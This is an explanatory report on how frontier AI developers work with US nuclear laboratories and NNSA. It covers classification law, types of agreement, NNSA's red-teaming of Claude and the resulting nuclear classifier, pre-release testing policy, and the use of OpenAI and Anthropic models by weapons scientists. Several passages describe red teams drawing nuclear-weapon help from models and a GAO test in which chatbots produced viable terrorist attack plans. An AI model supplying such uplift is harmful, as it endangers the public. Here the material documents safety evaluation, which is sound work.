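# Partnerships between frontier AI developers and nuclear weapons and energy laboratories

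## The laboratories, the nuclear security agency and what AI companies supply

Under partnerships with US nuclear weapons and energy laboratories, AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give the US Department of Energy (DOE) access to their most capable general-purpose models (frontier models). DOE owns 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear warheads through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency. The partnerships began in 2024. In some, government nuclear experts try to get a model to give dangerous answers. In others, scientists use a model in their own work, sometimes on a classified network (one cut off from the public internet and approved for secret information). In others still, companies contribute models and computing to a national research programme.

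Much of the practical detail in these arrangements follows from what each side has to protect. The laboratories hold nuclear secrets that they are not allowed to show the companies. The companies need to protect their model weights, the file of numbers that is the trained model, because anyone who has that file can run the model.

### Warheads, energy and basic science

The Department of Defense and the Department of Energy (DOE) share responsibility for US nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines and sets the military requirements for the warheads they carry. DOE designs, produces and maintains the warheads through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which also works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism and supplies the Navy's reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security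 Enterprise* (2025) says that Congress set up NNSA in 2000 partly because of concerns about security in the weapons complex.

For fiscal year 2027, NNSA requested $27.4 billion for weapons, 35% more than the previous year, and $2.4 billion for nonproliferation and counterterrorism, 1% more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Both parts of the agency have reason to deal with AI companies, but their goals conflict. Weapons staff want to get more nuclear physics out of AI models, while nonproliferation staff want to ensure that the public gets less.

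Three weapons laboratories report to NNSA. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, designed the nuclear explosive in every US weapon. Sandia, with sites in both states, designs the non-nuclear parts that arm, fuze and fire the explosive, and fits the complete weapon to the missile or bomber. The three laboratories employ about 35,600 people. Los Alamos also makes plutonium pits, the cores of warheads.

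These laboratories depend unusually heavily on computing. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after 1,054 tests, so scientists can't check ageing warheads by detonating one. They rely instead on simulation and on experiments such as the subcritical ones in Nevada, which use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. This work is called stockpile stewardship. Brandon Williams (2026), who heads NNSA, told a House committee in April that the agency was now "an organization focused on weapons production" and no longer only a scientific steward. It has seven warhead modernisation programmes running at once and a new subprogramme for designing and prototyping weapons concepts. A company that supplies a model for stewardship should probably expect some of the work to be on new weapons.

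Most of the other laboratories have little to do with warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024), that office oversees ten of the 17 laboratories, and its research ranges from nuclear physics to biology and the environment. The remaining four, including Idaho, which works on reactors, belong to other DOE offices. A laboratory's name does not reliably indicate what a given project is about. For example, Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, reported that these two weapons laboratories would lead 13 projects in the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led research programme, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

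The government itself runs only one of the 17 laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory (Anderson, the laboratory's director, in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*). Contractors run the other 16. A Honeywell subsidiary operates Sandia, and consortia that include the University of California operate Los Alamos and Livermore. NNSA has around 2,000 federal employees overseeing a complex of more than 60,000 people.

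The 16 belong to a legal class called federally funded research and development centres, which Gallo (2026) describes for Congress in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Contractor status frees them from many federal limits on pay and hiring. They also get more access to government data and suppliers' proprietary data than an ordinary contractor would. In return, they must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. The justification for the class is that neither the government nor private industry could do the work as well, and the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page gives the same justification for the laboratories. Frontier models are an awkward exception, because the companies are ahead in developing them and the laboratories are the customers.

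Laboratory work on warheads is separate from nuclear command, control and communications, the military-run systems that would carry a warning to the president and a launch order to a missile crew. A model that helps a Livermore physicist with a simulation has no connection to those systems. Specialists treat AI in command systems as a separate subject, and the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that published Murphy's *Two Black Boxes*, has a separate programme on it.

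### Restricted Data, clearances and need-to-know

Nuclear secrets have their own legal category, Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act created in 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what DOE has since released or moved to another category. Ordinary government information becomes classified when an official decides it should be, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified until DOE's director of classification has ruled on it.

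The director starts with two lists. The first, of information presumed secret, covers detailed designs of nuclear explosives, the behaviour of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion (where that is useful mainly for weapons), and details of the critical steps in making nuclear material. The second, of information presumed open, covers basic physics and chemistry, civilian reactors, most properties of plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure, and general descriptions of how production processes work. The director then weighs how widely known the information is, whether it would help another state or a terrorist group build a weapon, and what the public would gain from having it. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify the information. The same subject can therefore include both open and secret information. For example, the outline of a production process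 is likely to be open and the details of its critical components secret. The internet text used to train a model contains a great deal about such outlines and perhaps, where something has leaked, a little about the secret details.

A person needs a Department of Energy (DOE) access authorisation to see Restricted Data. DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page describes this as almost the same as another agency's security clearance, except that it gives access to Restricted Data. The two grades are L and Q. Under the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors, L gives access to Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, the lowest of three. Warhead design generally requires Q.

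People with a clearance must also have a need-to-know. The commission's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations define this as a decision by someone who already holds the information that the recipient requires that specific item for an authorised government task. A cleared engineer from an AI company who installs a model at Los Alamos may have no need to know any of a warhead's dimensions. Private firms can get permits for some Restricted Data, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires the employer to apply on behalf of its staff. But the Department of Energy grants those permits for civil uses of atomic energy, so they do not help a developer learn what information would be useful to someone building a bomb.

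A weapons scientist can't simply tell an AI company which of its model's answers are dangerous. Suppose the company's red team (people who test a model by trying to draw harmful output from it) gets a page about implosion from the model and wants to know whether it is right. The scientist could judge that and the red team could not, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the secrecy or technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. The stated reason is that comment can do more damage than the text did. Confirming a guess turns it into knowledge, and rejecting one rules out a wrong path, so enough rejections would amount to instruction. The provision strictly covers open literature, and a private transcript is not quite that,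 but the same reasoning applies. A complete list of forbidden answers would be worse than any single verdict, because the list would itself be a guide to weapon design.

Government experts can test the model themselves and give its developer findings that are less detailed than the secret information behind them. NNSA has worked with Anthropic in roughly this way.

DOE may also classify information that a private party generated without a government contract, although only the secretary or deputy secretary can do so, in writing and with a public notice that need not reveal any details. The same rules cover classification by compilation, in which facts that are harmless individually become classified when combined. Much of what a language model does can fairly be described as combining scattered facts, but how far these provisions would cover its output is an open question. A developer has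 good reason to want an answer before its own testers come across information that might be classified.

### What a company can hand over

With hosted access, the model stays on servers that the company or a cloud provider controls, and the laboratory's scientists send it prompts. The company discloses very little this way, but even if none of the prompts is secret, an attentive reader could infer what the laboratory is working on from a month of prompts about one alloy at one range of pressures. A contract can forbid the company to keep or read the prompts, but the laboratory must still trust the company to comply and to keep its systems secure.

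When a company hands over a model's weights, the laboratory runs the model on its own machines and the company sees none of the prompts. The company also loses its usual means of noticing misuse, and it cannot correct or withdraw the model without the laboratory's help. It has to trust the laboratory to protect the weights, which a thief could copy. OpenAI supplied weights for use on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that gives all three weapons laboratories access to OpenAI's models.

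Engineers from the AI company fit the model to an unfamiliar machine and show scientists how to use it well. To work on a classified network, they need a security clearance. The engineers learn something about what the laboratory does, while its staff learn how the model behaves and where it fails. Both the classification rules and the contract govern what the engineers may take back to the company.

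Computing credits are free or discounted use of a company's servers. They carry the same exposure as any hosted access, and they also create dependence, because a laboratory that has built its procedures around one product will find it hard to switch when the credits run out. Companies know this, and Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* pointed out that the big developers offered their services to the federal government cheaply in 2025 in the hope of wide uptake.

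The Department of Energy (DOE) can offer AI companies resources in return. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page (2024) lists supercomputers, scientific data, experience in testing models for nuclear and other threats, and federal land for data centres.

### Which agreements bind

Press releases tend to call all of these deals partnerships, regardless of their legal form. The least binding form is the memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties hope to do together. It normally doesn't require anyone to spend money or deliver anything, and either party can withdraw, though a confidentiality clause may be binding.

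A cooperative research and development agreement is binding. Congress created this type of agreement in the 1980s to get federal research into industry. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the company, which can contribute both money and people. The agreement settles in advance who owns the inventions and how long the results stay confidential. Contractors run nearly all the laboratories, so the contractor usually signs for the laboratory, with DOE's approval.

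An enterprise licence is an ordinary commercial contract for many users at one organisation. It binds the buyer to the developer's terms, which usually include its use policy, the rules on what its models may do. A company's own rules are therefore most likely to apply to laboratory scientists under this type of agreement, unless the parties negotiate an exception. Under a procurement contract, by contrast, the government buys under its own regulations, states its requirements, and normally keeps the right to end the contract when it chooses.

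A House bill for fiscal year 2027 would let the NNSA administrator use "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The Senate committee's version had no such provision when the Congressional Research Service compared the two in July 2026.

Binding agreements can still be short-lived. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, had made Anthropic's model Claude available to all three branches of government under a single deal. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and the GSA ended the deal, Axios reported. The terms of agreements are also hard to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the news site The Intercept had to sue to see records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google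 and xAI. Those are military contracts, but outsiders face much the same difficulty in finding out what a laboratory has promised a developer.

### Three kinds of arrangement

The purpose of a deal matters more than its legal form. When experts test a model for danger, they assess a product that the public can use, and in particular its uplift, which is how much it improves someone's ability to do harm beyond what their other sources allow. When scientists use a model in laboratory work, they produce research, and the laboratory is a customer that wants fewer refusals. Shared infrastructure connects the companies' models to DOE's computers and data for many users at once, and the Genesis Mission is the main example.

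The same institution can have more than one of these roles. Los Alamos published a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in October 2024, and the agreement to run OpenAI's models on Venado followed in January 2025. *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"*, OpenAI's own account, gives both dates. The overlap is not improper, but a laboratory that is about to become a company's customer is a less independent examiner of its models.

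The table lists the main arrangements. Its OpenAI entries for 2024 and early 2025 are based on the same chronology, and its entry for Claude at Livermore and Berkeley is based on Axios's reporting.

| Company | Laboratory or agency | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | NNSA | From 2024 | Testing for danger |
| OpenAI | Los Alamos (biosciences) | July 2024 | Testing for danger |
| OpenAI | Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia (Venado) | January 2025 | Laboratory work |
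| OpenAI | Nine laboratories (one-day event, about 1,500 scientists) | February 2025 | Laboratory work |
| Anthropic | Livermore and Berkeley | In use by February 2026 | Laboratory work |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and others | DOE (Genesis Mission) | December 2025 | Shared infrastructure |

Views on these partnerships fall into roughly four camps. Supporters of testing hold that only government nuclear experts can tell whether a model is dangerous, so developers should let them test it. Others argue that the scientists responsible for the warheads should have the best models available, on their own classified machines. A third group favors a shared platform because they expect models, supercomputers and decades of laboratory data to speed up science far more together than apart. Critics would keep private AI companies away from nuclear secrets altogether, because they doubt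 that either the companies or the government can manage the resulting errors, leaks and dependence.

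## The case for testing models with government nuclear experts

A developer has the model but cannot reliably judge its answers about weapon design. NNSA's specialists often could, but they don't build the models and see only what a company chooses to give them. Anthropic made the case for government testing by explaining that the sensitivity of weapons information makes the risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Wendin Smith, then NNSA's head of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for this kind of evaluation.

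A company that guesses too cautiously about which nuclear questions are dangerous will block reactor engineering students, but if it guesses too loosely, it may help someone it would never knowingly help.

### How NNSA tested Claude

The testing began in April 2024, the month given both in Anthropic's account of the partnership and by Axios, which broke the story that November. The February date that also circulates is when the first phase was due to end. Axios described a pilot programme running through February, meaning February 2025, and corrected an earlier version that had called this an extension. The work continued afterwards, and Anthropic later wrote of a full year of red teaming by NNSA staff.

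Before the examiners could test Claude, Anthropic had to give them access to it in a secure environment, because their questions may contain Restricted Data, and typing those questions into the ordinary Claude service would disclose it. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, whose government business includes data centres approved for Top Secret material. Anthropic believes this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

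In that environment, NNSA staff tried to get Claude to produce material that would help someone misuse nuclear technology, especially to make a weapon. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. Both models were already public when NNSA tested them, so any risk the pilot measured already existed, and the pilot came too late to delay either release. Anthropic disclosed no findings from the pilot, and its later account omits the number of testers, the number of prompts and how NNSA scored the answers.

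In the last step, NNSA used its red teaming results to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and Anthropic used the list to build its nuclear classifier, a filter for conversations with Claude.

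From NNSA's tests, Anthropic learns what kinds of conversation to worry about, but it probably does not learn which of Claude's answers were correct. That is enough to build a filter, but it is much less help to a team that wants to remove a particular piece of knowledge from the next model's training data, because the team would have to know what the knowledge was. Anthropic also cannot rerun the test by itself when it has a new model. It has to go back to NNSA each time, and developers release new models every few months.

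Anthropic has said it will share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers can set up the same arrangement with NNSA. Companies take part voluntarily, and political disputes can disrupt the work from the government's side, as President Trump's February 2026 order against Anthropic's products showed.

### The mandate from 2024

President Biden made this sort of testing policy on October 24, 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the job between two departments. The Department of Commerce, through its AI Safety Institute, would lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. Biden expressly excluded nuclear risk from Commerce's role and assigned it to the Department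 of Energy, which was to act mainly through NNSA.

Within 120 days, NNSA was to "seek to develop" a capability for rapid, systematic testing, with facilities for both classified and unclassified tests and access to Restricted Data and threat intelligence. It was to write automated tests, keep them current, and build an interface for human red teamers. It also had to work out the legal and technical means of bringing models in quickly, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once NNSA had a model at the right classification level, it had 30 days to finish a first evaluation. Where appropriate, it was to test the model again after fine-tuning (extra training on chosen material) that might bring out more ability. The second test matters because anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, so its behaviour at release is a poor guide to what it can eventually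 do.

Biden required the department to send the president an assessment every year but did not ask for a public version. The assessment had to summarise each nuclear evaluation, state whether the methods were adequate, and recommend any corrections needed, which could include steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data.

The deadlines fell in February, April and July 2025, after President Trump had taken office. On his first day, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had led to the memorandum. The revocation did not in itself cancel the memorandum, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the programme NNSA completed on time, or at all.

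In the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), Hruby, then NNSA's administrator, welcomed the assignment. She said the government had a responsibility both to evaluate AI's possible effects and to harness it for nuclear missions, and she evidently saw no tension between the two roles.

Two further arrangements connected NNSA to the rest of the government. The Departments of Energy and Commerce had signed a memorandum of understanding on testing AI models earlier in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). Then on November 20, Commerce set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*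 includes radiological and nuclear security in the taskforce's remit. The members were to develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together. The Department of Energy brought in ten of its laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't keep examiners from measuring a model's knowledge. The agreements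 also allow testing in classified environments.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI's agreements focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. NIST's announcement of the new agreements does not mention nuclear risk either. CAISI's role in nuclear testing is probably to give other agencies' specialists access to models. It is the companies' main point of contact in government, and evaluators from other agencies may join its tests, so an NNSA specialist could test a Google or xAI model that way. Whether any has done so is not public.

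### Pre-release testing since June 2026

The government's newer scheme for examining models before release gives NNSA no stated role. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He put three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), a signals-intelligence service separate from NNSA. They were to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, but nothing in the order is to be read as a licensing requirement.

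The order does not mention the Department of Energy, NNSA or nuclear risk. The closest it comes to giving either agency a role is a phrase about coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate".

Officials finished the details of the framework in August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that a White House official described the result as a set of tests of hacking capabilities. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In late August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies. The unpublished framework could contain a nuclear test, but on the public evidence, NNSA can take part only if the lead agencies invite it.

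This matters less for the biggest closed models. A model good enough at hacking to meet NSA's threshold is likely to be among the best at physics too, and once the government has it, testing it for nuclear risks is easier to arrange. The larger gap concerns open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the framework would not apply to them, although Biden's memorandum had directed NNSA to prepare to test them. Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, but their developers cannot filter or withdraw them after release.

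### OpenAI's biological test at Los Alamos

Government specialists have also tested models for biological risk, where more of the relevant knowledge is public. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a joint evaluation that would measure how much GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, helped trained biologists and novices carry out ordinary laboratory tasks. These tasks, which included growing cells and inserting foreign genetic material into a host organism, are harmless but stood in for the practical skills needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's earlier tests had looked at written answers. At Los Alamos the model would also use images and speech, so that a beginner could, for example, show it a failed culture and ask what had gone wrong.

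This is a good design because it measures uplift in people instead of knowledge in a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) called the collaboration successful and said the company had worked closely with "wet labs" (laboratories that handle living material) to assess the risk of bioweapons, but it gave no number of participants, comparison group or findings. The Los Alamos report on o1-preview is unlikely to contain the results of a trial built around voice and vision, because that model took only text at its launch.

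OpenAI added that it expected the biological work to lead to wider safety collaborations on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. A nuclear version of the bench trial would be much harder to run, because compressing plutonium has no stand-in as harmless as cell culture, which is taught to undergraduates.

### What the public learns from a classified test

The public knows very little about the NNSA tests beyond which two Claude models the pilot covered, roughly when it took place, and that the work led to a filter. Whether either model gave an examiner a worrying response is not publicly known. The filter is weak evidence that one did, because a careful company might well build one even if the tests found nothing worrying.

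Secrecy about the answers themselves is easy to justify, but an agency that wants to be able to withhold a bad overall verdict must also withhold the good ones. If NNSA publicly cleared four models and then declined to comment on the fifth, people would infer that the fifth had done badly, and anyone seeking nuclear weapons information would know which model to try.

That means outsiders have to trust the examiner. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to the same feature in the hacking tests, where the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes bringing in assessors with secure facilities and no financial stake in the outcome, such as the federally funded research centres that already work for the Pentagon.

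This remedy is harder to apply to testing models' nuclear knowledge, because the research centres that know most about warheads are the weapons laboratories, which are part of NNSA and not independent of the companies. A better candidate might be a panel of academics with clearances, like JASON, the group of scientific advisers that has reviewed NNSA's work on ageing plutonium pits. Such a panel could check the test without publishing it.

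Government testers can publish their findings when the subject allows it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in November 2026 that its investigators had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Anyone can read that finding and ask the companies about it. The Claude pilot has produced no comparable public finding.

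### Whether outside physicists could do as well

Even if much of the physics is in textbooks, a few good professors without clearances might not be able to test models on their own and publish the results. Between 1964 and 1967, Livermore had a handful of young physicists with no access to weapons secrets design a nuclear explosive from the open literature. They arrived at a credible design, but they could not test their ideas themselves. When they wanted an experiment, they described it in writing, and experienced weapons designers with clearances calculated the outcome and passed it back.

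Outside physicists can write probing questions to test an AI model and spot answers that break the laws of physics, but they can't settle whether a plausible answer about the critical details is correct, which is the judgement that would matter most. If they worked it out for themselves, they could hardly publish the answer.

Developers who build tests from open material run into this limit early. They usually write questions on nuclear engineering and nonproliferation, take the answers from unclassified sources, and count how many the model gets right. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model describes tests that rely only on unclassified information, and mentions classified evaluations whose findings the company could not discuss. Some tests leave the subject out, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a well-known public set of questions from 2024 that covers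 biology, chemistry and hacking. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a joint project with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, looks at how models respond to questions of nuclear policy, where the answers are not secret.

A test scored against public answers can show only that a model has learned published information. Checking whether the model can also produce correct information that remains secret requires an evaluator who knows the secret answers.

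Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that there is anything further to find. Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that a model that never had access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal. Khlaaf was criticising Anthropic's filter, and *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025) raises the same question about the whole project, but the argument applies equally to the testing. The objection would be fair if developers knew exactly what was in their training data, but they collect more text than anyone can read, and a company without clearances would not recognise a leaked detail. A model might also arrive at something sensitive by compiling unclassified information, without any leak. Khlaaf may still turn out to be right about the models so far, but checking that takes someone who knows the secrets. The objection is therefore a reason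 to expect NNSA's tests to find little, more than a reason to skip them.

Outsiders would do at least as well as NNSA on other questions. They can measure how easily users get around a model's refusals, compare different companies' models, and repeat the tests on every release. They can also test whether novices with a model solve unclassified problems in nuclear engineering faster than novices with a search engine. This may be the most important measurement if the danger is that models make public knowledge easier to use. None of these tests requires Restricted Data, and Biden's memorandum provided for unclassified tests at NNSA alongside the classified ones. NNSA could run the unclassified tests with university physicists and publish the methods and scores, while withholding the smaller set of questions that only NNSA can grade.

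## The case for giving weapons scientists the best models

NNSA's nuclear examiners check whether public models give nuclear answers they shouldn't, but the agency's weapons staff want the same models to help with their nuclear work. Since 2025 they have had some of that help. Los Alamos put OpenAI's o3 on a classified supercomputer, and Anthropic made Claude available to all Livermore staff. The laboratories want the models partly for the work itself and partly to keep up with everyone else.

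### Why the laboratories want them

In the autumn of 1943, two Los Alamos physicists raced a team of people with desk calculators against IBM punched-card machines on the same problem. The two sides were level for two days, until the people got tired. When Joshua Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, scientists there made much the same case for AI, that it does more work, faster, and without a break.

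Since the last explosive test in 1992, the laboratories have relied even more heavily on computers. Bob Webster, Los Alamos's deputy director of weapons, told Vox that computing in the 1980s was too primitive to replace new test data, and that designers now run calculations that were once impossible. Gary Grider, who directs the laboratory's high-performance computing, described giving a simulated weapon "the disease that we want" and blowing it up a thousand different ways.

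This is a better argument for supercomputers than for ChatGPT. Physics codes simulate the explosion, and a language model doesn't replace them, but it can help scientists write and repair the codes, set up the runs and read the results. That may still be very useful at a laboratory where so much of the work is software. Grider, a career programmer, hopes Los Alamos can "get out of the code business" altogether.

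Language models are more obviously suited to searching DOE's archives, which hold the results of decades of weapons tests and experiments. Some of DOE's old research survives only as handwritten notes, paper files or photographic film. DOE wants AI to search this material, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, had "no doubt" that it contains interesting things nobody has found yet. DOE also plans an automated assistant for experiments like those at a Los Alamos facility where giant X-ray machines film mock materials as they implode. The assistant would help schedule the experiments and adjust them while they run. Lin sees all this as one more step in a long history of weapons computing.

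Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, listed current uses of AI in an NNSA statement (2025): analysing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments, and running facilities better.

Some of the scientists want to change the weapons as well as maintain them. Mike Lang, who directs Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could help find a high explosive that does not go off when dropped, or one made without toxic chemicals. He also wanted components that are cheaper and easier to manufacture. A safer explosive is easy to support if the country is going to have warheads anyway, but cheaper manufacture is more contentious because it makes a larger arsenal more affordable.

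When Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced its agreement with OpenAI in January 2025, the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, argued more broadly that threats to the country were becoming more complex and more pressing, and that the laboratory needed new technology to meet them. He did not name the threats, but the announcement mentioned earlier detection of biological and cyber threats. That is reasonable work for a language model but has little to do with warheads.

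By August, Mason was also arguing that the partnership would help the United States keep "a competitive advantage in AI". Neither Mason nor Robbins described what a rival's weapons laboratory does with language models, so the argument rests on a reasonable guess that rivals will use whatever works. Lang thinks framing AI development as an arms race with China is a mistake.

France has the clearest counterpart among allies. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral that also gives the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) access to the company's models. The CEA's military division designs France's warheads, but the CEA also does a great deal of civilian research, so the agreement alone does not establish that any warhead designer uses a Mistral model.

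The most practical argument is that laboratories that waited to build their own equivalent models would leave their scientists with worse tools than they have at home. Government weapons programmes used to be years ahead of industry in computing, but Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, says that with AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role". Demand for OpenAI's model was overwhelming from the start, and Grider was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". This suggests that staff would object to losing the model, but it is weak evidence that the model improves research.

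Even so, a laboratory can fall behind by using AI too freely. Junior researchers have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that models now do quickly. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the National Security AI Office, told Vox that the laboratory would have to be "intentional" about training the next generation. Such training matters more in weapons science than in most fields, because almost everyone who worked on a live test has retired or soon will, and nobody outside the complex can train replacements.

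### How o3 reached Venado

OpenAI signed its agreement with the laboratories on January 30, 2025. It agreed to work with Microsoft, its preferred computing supplier, to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI called the laboratories' work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear material "highly consequential", and promised to review uses selectively.

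Politics helped set the timing of OpenAI's deal with the labs. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented the deal as support for the new Trump administration. The company announced it at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and administration officials, where it also planned to show them unreleased technology. It had never previewed a product for US officials in this way.

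Venado was less than a year old at the time. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had built it in 2024 around 2,560 Nvidia "superchips", which each combine an ordinary processor with one designed for AI. During its first year, scientists used it for unclassified research on materials, DNA and the electricity grid. Los Alamos had always planned to move it to a classified network afterwards.

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives brought o3's weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. They delivered the weights in person because Los Alamos's computers have no connection to the wider internet. The guards suggest that OpenAI thought the weights would be valuable to a thief.

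Vox dates Venado's move to the classified network to August 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that the machine was now running o3 for national security research, but said only that the move had come earlier in the year. The move cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using Venado, because researchers without a clearance cannot use a computer on a classified network.

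Researchers at the three weapons laboratories type their questions at desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT. In its announcement, OpenAI estimates that the national laboratories as a whole have about 15,000 scientists, but the number with access to o3 on Venado is not public. Clearance and need-to-know rules presumably still apply to what each researcher may put into a prompt or get back from a shared database.

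Los Alamos has not said that it has trained o3 on anything, and what the model has seen is easy to overstate. Vox reported that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons, and that results from past tests are now training data for AI. But Grider also showed Keating a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. When someone pastes a document into a prompt, o3 can use it for that conversation, but its weights stay the same. Training o3 on the document would put the information into the weights, and the file OpenAI delivered in a briefcase would become a nuclear secret.

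Los Alamos gave two examples of what it would use Venado for: studying how plutonium ages, and checking that safeguards against biological threats work. Plutonium is radioactive, and as its atoms decay they damage the surrounding metal and leave helium behind. Many of the pits in US warheads are decades old, so designers need to know how long these changes take to affect an explosion. The answer also affects how many new pits Los Alamos has to make, and how soon. A model could plausibly help by searching old measurements, writing analysis code or suggesting experiments. However, Los Alamos described the plutonium work as a plan, and did not say what o3 would contribute beyond Venado's simulations.

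Los Alamos and OpenAI have apparently not named any model on Venado later than o3, though they may have replaced it without an announcement. If o3 is still in use, scientists working on some of the government's hardest physics problems are using a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, while anyone with a subscription can use much newer ones. The agreement allowed for different o-series models, so the parties clearly expected to choose among them. But if weapons scientists need the best models, a single delivery meets that need for only a few months, because better models come out so often.

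### Claude at Livermore

Anthropic's arrangement with Livermore reached more people but was further removed from secret work. In July 2025, after a pilot and a March event at which about 3,200 employees tried the model, the company extended Claude for Enterprise, its product for large organisations, to about 10,000 scientists and other staff. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* describes uses ranging from fusion experiments and 3D printing to a centre that predicts how radioactive or toxic material would spread through the air after an accident. Claude could take in hundreds of documents at once, or a program of more than 100,000 lines.

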